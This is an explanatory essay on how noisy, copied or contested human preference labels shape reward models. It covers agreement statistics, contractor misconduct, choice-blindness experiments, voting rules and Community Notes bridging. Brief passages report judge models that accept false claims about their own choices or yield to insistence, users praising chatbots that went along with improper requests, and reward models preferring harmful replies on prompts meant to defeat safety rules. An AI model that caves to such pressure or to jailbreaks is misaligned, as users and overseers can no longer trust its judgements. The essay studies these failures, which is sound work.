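Raw agreement between reviewers can look impressive when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 replies for dangerous advice, each flags ten, and their verdicts match on 86. If they had flagged ten each without reading anything, they would still have matched on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

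kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.22, which is poor. If each reviewer had flagged 50 of the 100 replies, chance agreement would be 0.5 and the same 86 matches would give 0.72. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to any number of reviewers and handles missing labels.

In a typical example from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), two of the authors separately read about 54 chatbot conversations and marked which user messages contained feedback on the chatbot's previous answer. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for feedback or none, 0.74 for positive, negative or none, and 0.60 for six categories.

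In their task, a written guideline defines what counts as feedback, so low agreement would have meant that someone was misapplying it. The medication scenario has no such guideline. Two honest reviewers agree on it 50.5% of the time, exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero even though neither has made a mistake. A kappa near zero is evidence of real disagreement only if the same reviewers agree with one another on clear cases and pass the repeat test.

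### Estimating each reviewer's reliability

Where a question does have a right answer, several fallible reviewers can do better than one. If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

A simple majority treats all three alike, although some reviewers are better than others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each person's error rate without knowing any of the answers. They had medical records in mind, where several clinicians may record different things about one patient. The method requires several reviewers per item and many items per reviewer, and it runs as a loop:

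1. Take the majority label on each item as its provisional answer.
2. For each reviewer, estimate how often they choose A when the provisional answer is A, and how often they choose A when it is B.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer on each item, giving more weight to reviewers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose the loop estimates that one reviewer is 90% accurate and two others are 60% accurate. The accurate reviewer says A, and the other two say B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 4, so A has an 80% probability of being right even though the majority chose B. Keeping separate error rates for A and B also makes it possible to detect a reviewer who always says A. That reviewer's label leaves the odds unchanged, because they would give it whichever answer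 was right.

The method assumes that each item has one right answer, so it is dangerous for value questions. Suppose a batch of scenarios all set a friend's privacy against their safety, and the same 55 people favour privacy every time while the same 45 favour safety. The larger group determines the provisional answers in step 1. Step 2 then rates the other 45 people as error-prone, although they differ on principle, and step 3 reduces their weight. It is safer to estimate reliability on factual questions, such as whether a reply lists the warning signs of a relapse, and to use those estimates only to decide whose labels to keep on contested questions.

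The method also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all three reviewers in the earlier example copy their answers from the same chatbot, and the chatbot is right 80% of the time, their majority is also right 80% of the time, so the second and third reviewers add nothing. Two copiers are enough to cause this, because their matching votes always form a majority. Copiers also agree with each other almost perfectly, which misleadingly raises kappa and leads the Dawid-Skene loop to rate them as the most reliable people in the group.

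### Contractors who use AI or stop trying

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on 22 September that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their work for this kind of copying. Cox obtained internal documents that state the ban on AI and mention projects with more than ten thousand contractors, but his evidence for the dismissals comes mainly from anonymous interviews. Two of three contractors told him that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of these said it happens "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work. The only on-the-record account comes from Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors and says that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. None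 of this shows what share of the labels came from a chatbot.

According to one of the documents, the people who check contractors' work must not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look instead for repeated words, characteristic punctuation and very fast completion, and they must not tell contractors which signs they noticed. Most of these signs depend on written text, such as the request summaries and critiques that contractors write in Cox's earlier reporting. When a contractor only chooses between A and B, a checker could detect copying from a chatbot only by the timing of the choices or their similarity to the chatbot's own. Control questions don't help, since a chatbot will usually answer them correctly.

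Other developers let reviewers use AI under certain conditions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, let human reviewers consult search engines and language models, and required a search for fact-checking tasks. Reviewers were responsible for the final judgement and could not leave it to a model. The team used the human-verified labels to test its reward models. It trained the reward models on labels that language models had produced using the human-verified examples as a guide.

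Whether this kind of help is harmful depends on the question. Looking up whether a drug can be stopped safely without tapering makes the reviewer's label more accurate. But when the question is whether to break a friend's confidence, the developer wants the reviewer's own judgement, and a chatbot's opinion replaces it.

Cox also spoke to a fourth anonymous contractor, who had worked for various AI companies. This person said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response, and doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too. They were partly right. If 10% of reviewers choose at random, a 55/45 split becomes 54.5/45.5. If the same 10% always choose the opposite of what they think, it becomes 54/46, which is twice the shift but still small. But when each comparison gets only one label, as in PRISM, no other reviewer can outvote a bad one.

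Careless work also has causes that checks on individuals won't remove. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among workers with a target time per task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. The sample is small, and both organisations campaign for better conditions, but hurried work by people without proper training is a likely source of the flips in the arithmetic above.

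### Strain that a whole workforce shares

A large enough sample cancels out random mistakes, but not systematic ones. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that long exposure to distressing material, or other sustained stress at work, could cause systematic mistakes by changing what reviewers reward. They guess that reviewers under strain come to prefer replies that validate the user's feelings immediately and take longer to move on to practical advice.

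If a share s of the labels comes from strained reviewers, and strain makes them more likely by an amount d to choose the comforting reply, the recorded share choosing that reply rises by s × d. For example, if s is 20% and d is 15 points, it rises by three points. If A is the more comforting reply to the medication question, the split moves from 55/45 to 58/42, and the score gap rises from 0.20 to 0.32. Collecting more labels from the same workforce will not correct this. A repeat test might also miss it, because each reviewer might give the same answer twice under the same conditions.

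Shared conditions also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk borrow a standard formula from survey statistics, in which a sample's effective size is its actual size divided by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ,

where n is the number of people in each cluster, such as one contractor's office, and ρ is the correlation between their answers. For 1,000 reviewers in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, and the thousand people carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. The margin of error on a near-even split grows from about 3 points to about 14, too wide to tell 55/45 from a tie. Copied answers are the extreme case: with a correlation of 1, two hundred people using the same chatbot count as one.

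Nobody has tested the hypothesis. The 0.1 is an illustration, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the correlation among RLHF reviewers has never been measured directly. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and little comes from people who compare chatbot replies. The most direct of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's five predictions is that the more distressing content a reviewer sees, the more they prefer replies that validate the user, but only companies hold the records needed to test this.

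They also describe a pilot that outsiders could run on three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, using 200 prompts and five replies to each. The pilot would show whether their measures of emotional style work, but they say it could not show whether strain was the cause. A company could learn more by giving the same scenario to reviewers at the start and end of a shift, or before and after a batch of disturbing prompts.

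### Swapped choices and reassuring test scores

An experiment published in March 2026 casts doubt on whether asking reviewers to explain their choices is an effective safeguard. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a technique from psychology called choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly replaces what someone chose and watches whether they notice. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After some choices, a new page displayed the chosen reply and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page displayed the rejected reply instead, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice.

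Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had preferred an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the same participant praised the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

The 91% is not an error rate for labels, since each original click may have been a good judgement. In 34.5% of the swaps, the written reason fitted the reply the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered their view and didn't read the page closely. In 21% the reason fitted the substituted reply, and in 35.5% it was too vague to fit either. The page also displayed only one reply, whereas professional labelling tools often keep both on the screen. People notice more swaps when they care about the subject. In earlier experiments on moral attitudes, cited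 by Wu, participants caught between a third and a half of them. The most important finding for a developer is that a fluent reason doesn't confirm the label beside it.

Participants' choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its reviewers about 63% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, those rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.12 and 0.26. Wu infers that 10 to 15% of the dataset's labels are noise, but that estimate depends on how much of the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion rather than mistakes. If all of it came from mistakes, and both sides made them at the same rate, each side would have to choose wrongly about 25% of the time to produce 63% agreement.

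Wu then tested whether a developer would notice bad labels after training. He flipped between 10% and 50% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training labels at random, trained reward models of two sizes, and measured how often each gave the higher score to the reply that reviewers had preferred, on test labels he left alone. With 10% flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% by 4.5. Few developers would investigate a drop of 0.9 points. Yet the model with 10% of its labels flipped disagreed with the clean model on 11% of the test pairs, and the average score gap halved when flips reached 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger. (The formula at the start of this section gives 25% for a narrow split and a little under 20% for a 90/10 one.)

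Accuracy reveals little because it doesn't measure the size of the gap between scores, and training the language model depends on that size. In the medication scenario, A scores higher whether the gap is 0.20 or 0.12, so an accuracy test counts both as correct. With the penalty β at 0.1, however, the idealised calculation from the first section gives A in 88% of replies for a gap of 0.20 and in 77% for a gap of 0.12.

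Label errors do the most damage in close calls. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps almost destroyed the signal in both reward models, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Contested scenarios are likely to be among the close calls. Noisier labels also made the models rely more on reply length. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped.

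To see the effect on behaviour, Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and selected the reply that each reward model scored highest. The clean model then judged these picks. With half the labels flipped, the corrupted model's picks were no better than random, even though the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. Flipping half the labels is extreme because it leaves no information in them, and Wu did not carry out full reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that the danger exists but not how large it is at realistic noise levels. Comparing several trained models with clean ones revealed even 10% flips, but a developer can only do that with labels known to be good.

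Replacing people with judge models doesn't solve the problem. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had chosen the reply they had actually rejected. Nine corrected this almost every time, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33% of trials. When Wu instead reported their choice correctly but insisted that the other reply was much better, the typical model agreed about 91% of the time.

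Some faults come from bugs rather than from reviewers' or judges' decisions. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by reading the data months after the dataset's release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred reply in nearly half the examples.

### Feedback from ordinary users

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes know what they wanted from it, which hired reviewers don't. But the developer can't easily put control questions into their conversations or ask them to judge the same reply again a month later. They may also approve of a reply for reasons other than its quality, as the thumbs-up data behind the April 2025 GPT-4o update suggests.

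The chat-log study by Liu and colleagues examined feedback that users give in passing, such as "Great job!" or a request to fix an error. The logs came from LMSYS, where people mainly tried out and compared models, and WildChat, where they mostly did everyday tasks. Praise was rare, and in both sets it tended to follow prompts that were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read examples and found users praising the chatbot for going along with improper requests. The prompts that led to praise were the highest in quality in WildChat but the lowest in LMSYS, where many were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. Depending on the site, praise can therefore indicate a broken safeguard rather than a good answer.

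Extracting this feedback adds more noise. When GPT-4o-mini searched whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. The researchers then trained two small language models to repeat what users had praised and avoid what they had criticised. One model improved clearly when trained on WildChat feedback, but the other got worse on WildBench, a set of long and difficult requests.

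Liu and colleagues also used the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers to take account of the complaint, then trained the small models on the rewrites. With WildChat's complaints, these models scored higher than models trained on fresh answers to the same prompts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test conversations, but lower on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely.

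Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, look for attentive users without asking them anything extra. Their idea is to take the two replies on the screen from different models, one stronger than the other. Someone who reads both should prefer the stronger model's reply more often than not, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. They write

P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2),

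where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. It is the noise formula again, with η in place of 1 − 2f. If μ is 0.74, a user who picks the stronger model 62% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5. The full method alternates, much as Dawid and Skene's does, between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users. The developer then discards labels from the least attentive.

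Users' choices alone aren't enough to estimate μ and η separately. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or barely attentive with μ at 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest having experts label a few dozen examples to establish μ. Estimating one user's attentiveness also takes many labels. With 50 labels, chance can shift a user's 62% rate of picking the stronger model by about 7 points either way, which changes the attentiveness estimate by almost 0.3.

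In their main tests, keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 points. When both replies came from the same model, filtering brought no gain, as the formula predicts. The users were simulated, with a reward model choosing for the attentive ones and random choices for the careless ones, so nobody in the experiment had an unusual but sincere preference. A real user who likes the weaker model's replies because they are shorter or warmer would look inattentive. If the stronger model usually advised talking to the friend first, people who would tell the family could be filtered out for their opinion.

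### Which checks catch which fault

The checks miss different problems, so a developer should combine them. Repeats and controls are a sensible start because they take little effort and don't require reviewers to agree with one another.

| Fault | What is likely to catch it | What is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Random or hurried clicks | Repeat questions, controls, very short completion times | The reward model's accuracy |
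| Always picking the first reply | Repeats with the order reversed | Repeats in the same order |
| Picking the worse reply on purpose | Controls, where the score falls below chance | Repeats, if the person does it every time |
| Copying a chatbot | Comparison with popular chatbots' choices, signs in written comments | Controls, kappa, Dawid-Skene |
| Strain across a workforce | The same scenario at different points in a shift, or with another workforce | Kappa, test labels from the same people |
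| Swapped or wrongly recorded labels | Showing both replies with the recorded choice marked, reading raw records | Written reasons |
| Inattentive ordinary users | Choices between a stronger and a weaker model | Thumbs-up totals |
| Real disagreement that looks like noise | People who match themselves on repeats but not each other | Kappa alone, Dawid-Skene |

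## Combining reviewers who disagree

Even if the repeat and control questions turn up no problems and the 55/45 split on the medication scenario reflects different values, the developer has to train one model. This requires an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many reviewers' labels into one target. A developer who never picks a rule still uses one, because fitting a single reward model to everyone's labels implicitly counts them as votes.

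### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified that rule. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a reviewer's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Here that is mainly the reviewer's identity, since the input contains only the prompt and the answers. They proved that Bradley-Terry training on such labels ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. An answer's average points equal the sum of its win rates against each rival.

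Training raises an answer's score while the model predicts a lower average win rate for it against rival answers than reviewers gave it, and lowers the score while the prediction is too high. The score settles when the two averages match. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank answers in the same order as their average win rates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

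With only two answers, Borda count agrees with the majority, so A wins. Now add a third answer, C, which tells the user to phone the family behind the friend's back. (This is not the compromise that had the letter C in the rewritten question.) Everyone thinks C is worse than B. The 55% who favour talking to the friend rank A first, B second and C last. The 45% who want the family to know rank B first, C second and A last. The average points are:

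A: 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 0 = 1.10

B: 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45

C: 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.45

B now wins, although 55% of reviewers still prefer A to B. Adding C helps B more than A because every reviewer ranks B above C, while only 55% rank A above C.

A reward model would make the same switch. If reviewers compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B 0.53 above A. The model then predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when the true figure is 45%. With the penalty β at 0.1, the trained model in the first section's idealised calculation would give B about 200 times as often as A, instead of favouring A.

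If the developer draws the answers for each comparison at random, C only has to make up more than a tenth of the pool for B to overtake A. Whoever writes the candidate responses can therefore change the outcome without changing any labels, even by accident. If a language model happens to produce both a good and a clumsy version of "tell the family", that side gains an advantage, while a clumsy version of A would widen A's lead. For this reason, it is worth counting how many versions of each position are on the list.

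Voting theorists call C a *clone* of B, because every reviewer ranks the two on the same side of A. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy for near-duplicates that gives an answer less weight in training when there are many similar answers. This works for paraphrases that reviewers can hardly tell apart, if the developer has a good measure of similarity. But A would still lose here, because even if B and C shared a single answer's weight, C would make up a quarter of the pool and every reviewer would still firmly prefer B to it.

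The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models score all answers with shared parameters, which can break even Borda count's most basic guarantee, that if every reviewer prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen with a simple kind of reward model. The proof doesn't establish how often it happens.

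### Choosing a rule deliberately

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose openly how to combine conflicting reviews, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They expect the result to be fairer, less likely to miss something important and easier for people to accept. In one version of their proposal, several reviewers rank the same answers, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the developer trains the reward model only on the combined ranking. In another, a model learns to predict how people with given characteristics would rate an answer, and the developer combines its predictions for a simulated population. This could correct for an unrepresentative panel, but it relies on guesses about people who never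 took part. The paper reports no experiments on either version.

Its best argument is an example in which 23 voters rank three options and the winner depends on the voting rule. C wins under Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its votes. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ranked Pairs resolves this cycle by discarding the narrowest of these majorities, which makes B the winner.

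No rule avoids every such problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule except dictatorship can do all of the following: accept any set of individual rankings, return a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and decide between A and B solely by how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that the last condition should be relaxed. Some influence from third options is then unavoidable, but a developer can still avoid rules that are especially sensitive to clones, such as counting only first choices. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, its supporters may split evenly, with 26% choosing each floor, and the Indian restaurant would then win with 48%.

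| Rule | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, as in an ordinary reward model | Answers that most people can accept | Independence from the list of candidates |
| Majority on each pair | The larger group's choice | Any influence for the smaller group |
| Median rating | Resistance to exaggeration | Strong feelings away from the middle |
| Distribution of scores | The record of disagreement | A ready-made target |
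| Worst-off group first | People with the most to lose | Average satisfaction |
| Separate rewards | Each group's own view | A common standard |
| Bridging | Approval from opposing camps | Good answers that only one camp likes |

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the medication example, A beats both B and C, so adding C makes no difference. However, the vote discards the labels of the other 45%. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues and the losers have other chances to win. If the same 55 people put privacy first in every scenario, the other 45 lose every time.

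When majorities contradict one another, as with the 23 voters, a developer can use a *maximal lottery*, which chooses an answer at random with carefully set odds. The odds here would be 64% for B, 27% for A and 9% for C, and no other option or mixture would beat this lottery on average. But when one answer beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it, so a consistent minority never gets its preferred answer. In theory, the lottery does have an advantage over ordinary reward learning. Halpern and colleagues divide the best achievable average satisfaction by the average satisfaction a rule delivers, so lower is better. If reviewers' choices closely follow their preferences, the worst-case ratio for ordinary reward learning is at least about twice that for the lottery.

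Conitzer and colleagues show how using the median protects against exaggeration. Suppose three reviewers honestly rate a reply 3, 6 and 6, for a mean of 5. If the first reviewer enters 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, closer to what that person wanted, but the median stays at 6. By contrast, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. But the median also fails to reflect strong feelings that are sincere. If 55 of 100 people rate answer A at 70, the median is 70 whether the other 45 rate it at 60 or at zero.

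Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, described for example by a mean and a spread. They tested it on HH-RLHF, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, so the hidden context was the criterion used to label an answer rather than the person labelling it. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safety rules. One version of their model cut this to 13% when they scored each answer by a value near the bottom of its range, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. When they scored answers by the average instead, the same model preferred the harmful reply on 32% of the prompts, so the benefit came from using the low end of the range.

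Scoring each answer near the low end of its range across reviewers suits dangerous requests better than contested values, because it gives a few strong objectors something like a veto. In the medication scenario, A and B could both score badly, and an evasive reply would then rank first. One comparison per person is also too little to estimate the range. Halpern and colleagues report that two per person are enough under certain assumptions, which is a good reason to show each reviewer several pairs from the same scenario.

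**The worst-off group.** Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose that including the information lowers satisfaction by one unit for each of 80 richer students and raises it by 50 units for each of 20 poorer students. Average satisfaction would rise by 9.2 units, yet the students would vote 80 to 20 against including it.

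Averaging people's satisfaction would fix this case, if the developer could measure it. Some rules also favour spreading satisfaction evenly. One multiplies people's satisfaction scores, so an answer worth 2 to each of two people (product 4) beats one worth 3 to one and 1 to the other (product 3). Coyne cites a method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives priority in training to whichever group the model currently serves worst. Deciding which group that is is difficult. In the medication scenario, patients could lose their privacy and families could lose a relative, so both can claim to have the most at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

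A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each group, then let users choose between the resulting assistants or show them several answers. Conitzer and colleagues warn that this can divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need a single system, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict. Another problem arises in the medication scenario, where the user may get to choose between an assistant that respects confidences and one that puts safety first, but the friend whose privacy is at stake has no say.

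### How Community Notes finds agreement across camps

*Bridging* means an aggregation rule that favours what people who usually disagree both approve. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the model that scores the notes:

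predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The overall mean μ measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept i_u measures how generous an individual rater is. The rater's viewpoint factor f_u and the note's viewpoint factor f_n raise the predicted rating when they match and lower it when they clash. The software infers these viewpoints solely from which raters have agreed with each other in the past. The note intercept i_n accounts for what remains and serves as the note's helpfulness score. Because the fitting procedure attributes as much of the variation as possible to viewpoints, a note can get a high intercept only if raters with opposing viewpoints find it helpful.

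Suppose 100 volunteers rate replies to the medication scenario as helpful (1) or not helpful (0). Volunteers are not a representative panel, and 80 of them put privacy first (viewpoint +1) while 20 put safety first (viewpoint −1). For simplicity, μ is 0.4 and all raters are equally generous. A third reply suggests agreeing on a date by which the friend will call his doctor.

| Reply | Average from privacy camp (80) | Average from safety camp (20) | Plain average | Viewpoint f_n | Intercept i_n |
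|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: talk to the friend | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | +0.4 | 0.1 |
| B: tell the family | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agree a date | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 |

For A, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9 from the privacy camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.1 from the safety camp, as observed. A has the highest plain average, while the compromise has the highest intercept. A and B tie on the intercept even though A's camp is four times as large, so an overrepresented camp cannot win just by having more reviewers. It could still win by pretending to be two camps, and organised groups have reason to try. The real system has to estimate all these numbers together from incomplete ratings, so its scores are less tidy.

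### Training AI writers on community ratings

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose letting language models write notes while only people rate them. They call the training method *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. A reward model predicts how different types of rater would judge a draft, and the developer uses those predictions to calculate the draft's expected intercept, which serves as the reward. The intercept reflects only the approval that raters' viewpoints don't explain. Using a plain average as the reward would train the note-writing model to please whichever camp supplies the most ratings.

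The proposal comes with four warnings. A model trained to be rated helpful may learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. Human volunteers may lose interest if AI writes most of the notes. Notes may converge on a bland, inoffensive style, and Li and colleagues suggest countering this with an extra reward for novelty. Finally, too many notes could exhaust the raters.

X opened note writing to AI in September 2025, and its Community Notes team published field results a year later. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's own system, the Community Writer. It predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note, drafts notes with two versions of the Grok language model, and discards drafts that other models predict raters will reject. It also deletes published notes that get poor early ratings,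 sometimes after only three. The team trained one version of Grok on data about what raters had found helpful. The paper doesn't say that the intercept was the reward, so this is at most a partial test of the 2025 proposal.

During four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. A rating on one of its notes had a 29% chance of contributing to a helpful note, compared with 17% for the best human writers. Its notes came first on 60% of the posts where someone else also proposed one. Over the year to September 2026, the daily number of helpful notes from people and AI combined rose by 86%.

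These results are encouraging about rater overload, but they are much weaker evidence of accuracy, because the team built the system to predict raters' approval and then measured its success by that approval. A persuasive but false note would count as a success. Miller and colleagues do cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it dates from 2024, before AI began writing notes.

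The effect on volunteers is also unclear. On 42% of the posts with a helpful note, no human had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied, but the figure would be the same if people had given up competing with a faster writer. Humans remain important, since 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal. The comparison with other AI writers is weaker because it groups them together and doesn't adjust for their costs or the posts available to them.

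### Should the community decide?

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, makes the political case for this approach in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025). Tang argues that a few people in private companies currently define good behaviour for AI systems that billions use, although societies differ too much for any small group to do this well. Tang says social networks made the same mistake when they wrote global moderation rules centrally, and points to Facebook's failure to stop military disinformation against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Tang considers Community Notes an imperfect but better model, because it moves power away from the centre and people can audit it. Tang wants assistants to be tuned to particular communities through community feedback, and wants companies to publish the rules behind their models' behaviour.

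The main evidence is Taiwan's response to a wave of AI-generated scam advertisements in 2024. The government sent 200,000 text messages at random asking citizens what to do, and 447 people who mirrored the population deliberated in groups of ten. Parliament then passed new laws with unanimous support, and Tang writes that the advertisements were gone by 2025. This is good evidence that ordinary people can settle a technical policy question, but weaker evidence for training on a bridging score, because the citizens discussed a law at length and did not rate chatbot replies. The scam question was also less divisive, since hardly anyone defends scams, whereas 45% of reviewers would tell the friend's family. Tang accepts that critics will raise concerns about efficiency, coherence and the effort of coordination, but expects published rules to speed up improvement.

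One objection to bridging is that it favours bland answers. Halpern and colleagues note the same classic criticism of Borda count, which can rank an answer that everyone finds tolerable above a distinctive one that people love or hate. Suppose a reply says only that the situation is difficult and the user should talk to someone they trust. If both camps rate it 0.7, it beats a detailed plan that gets 1.0 from one camp and 0.3 from the other. Community Notes has some protection because a note has to correct something in particular. One study that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, so notes that pass do have substance. A chatbot's personal advice doesn't have to correct anything in particular, so its developer would need to test separately whether replies are useful.

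Bridging also leaves most cases undecided. *HelloFresh* (2024) reports that of the notes proposed in January 2024, 7,688 earned helpful status, 3,600 earned unhelpful status and 95,712 got no verdict. (These add up to 107,000, although the paper gives the total as 100,007.) In the June 2026 data, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for helpful status. The other 46% had enough ratings but still got no verdict. X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to say something to the user whose friend has stopped taking medication. Its developer therefore needs a fallback for when no reply wins support from reviewers who usually disagree, and that fallback will decide many of the hardest cases.

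The most serious objection is that bridging treats agreement as truth. Both camps might wrongly believe that a patient who feels well can safely stop any medicine, and a reply that repeats this would score highly with both. Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority helps here. If the question is factual, reviewers' judgements count only as far as they are informed, and people with relevant expertise should answer it. If the question is how to weigh privacy against safety, agreement between opposing camps is a good reason to adopt an answer, though it doesn't prove the answer right.

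Agreement between camps can also hide a minority whose views fit neither camp. Miller and colleagues describe a rater's viewpoint as a single number, which can capture one main line of disagreement. Suppose 5% of each camp have stopped a medication and rate the "agree a date" reply at zero because they would experience it as a threat. If everyone else rates it about 0.74, both camps still average 0.7 and the intercept stays at 0.3. For the medication scenario, a developer could have clinicians remove replies with factual errors, use bridging to choose among the rest, and check separately how people who have stopped a medication rated the winning reply.

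## Turning the judgements into a reward model, a rubric or a written rule

The combined reviews cover only the scenarios that people saw. The trained model will be used in many others, so the developer needs a way to apply the verdicts to new replies. The developer can train a reward model on the reviewers' labels, turn their reasons into the criteria of a rubric, or have staff condense both into a written rule. Each method treats the 55/45 split in the medication scenario differently.

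### Adding value labels to a reward model

Labels on contested questions are scarce next to the general comparisons of clarity, accuracy and usefulness that fill most preference datasets. A developer who pools the two has to decide how much each value label counts:

total loss = loss on general labels + w × loss on value labels.

With w = 1, every label counts the same. Suppose the general set contains 1,000 comparisons between a decisive answer and a tentative one, and reviewers preferred the decisive one 70% of the time. In the medication scenario, answer B ("tell the family now") sounds more decisive than A. The value set holds 100 labels on that scenario, 55 for A and 45 for B. If the reward model treats all of these as the same kind of choice, it learns a single score gap, which fits the weighted pool:

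share for A = (300 + 55w) / (1,000 + 100w).

At w = 1 the share is 32%, so the reward model scores B higher, although the reviewers chose A. At w = 10 the share is 42.5%, and the two answers score equally only at w = 40. At that weight, the reward model also gives equal scores to decisive and tentative answers to questions about spreadsheets, where most people wanted the decisive one. A higher weight also adds no information. The hundred labels now count as much as 4,000, but they still have the margin of error of a hundred (about ten points), and one careless click counts forty times.

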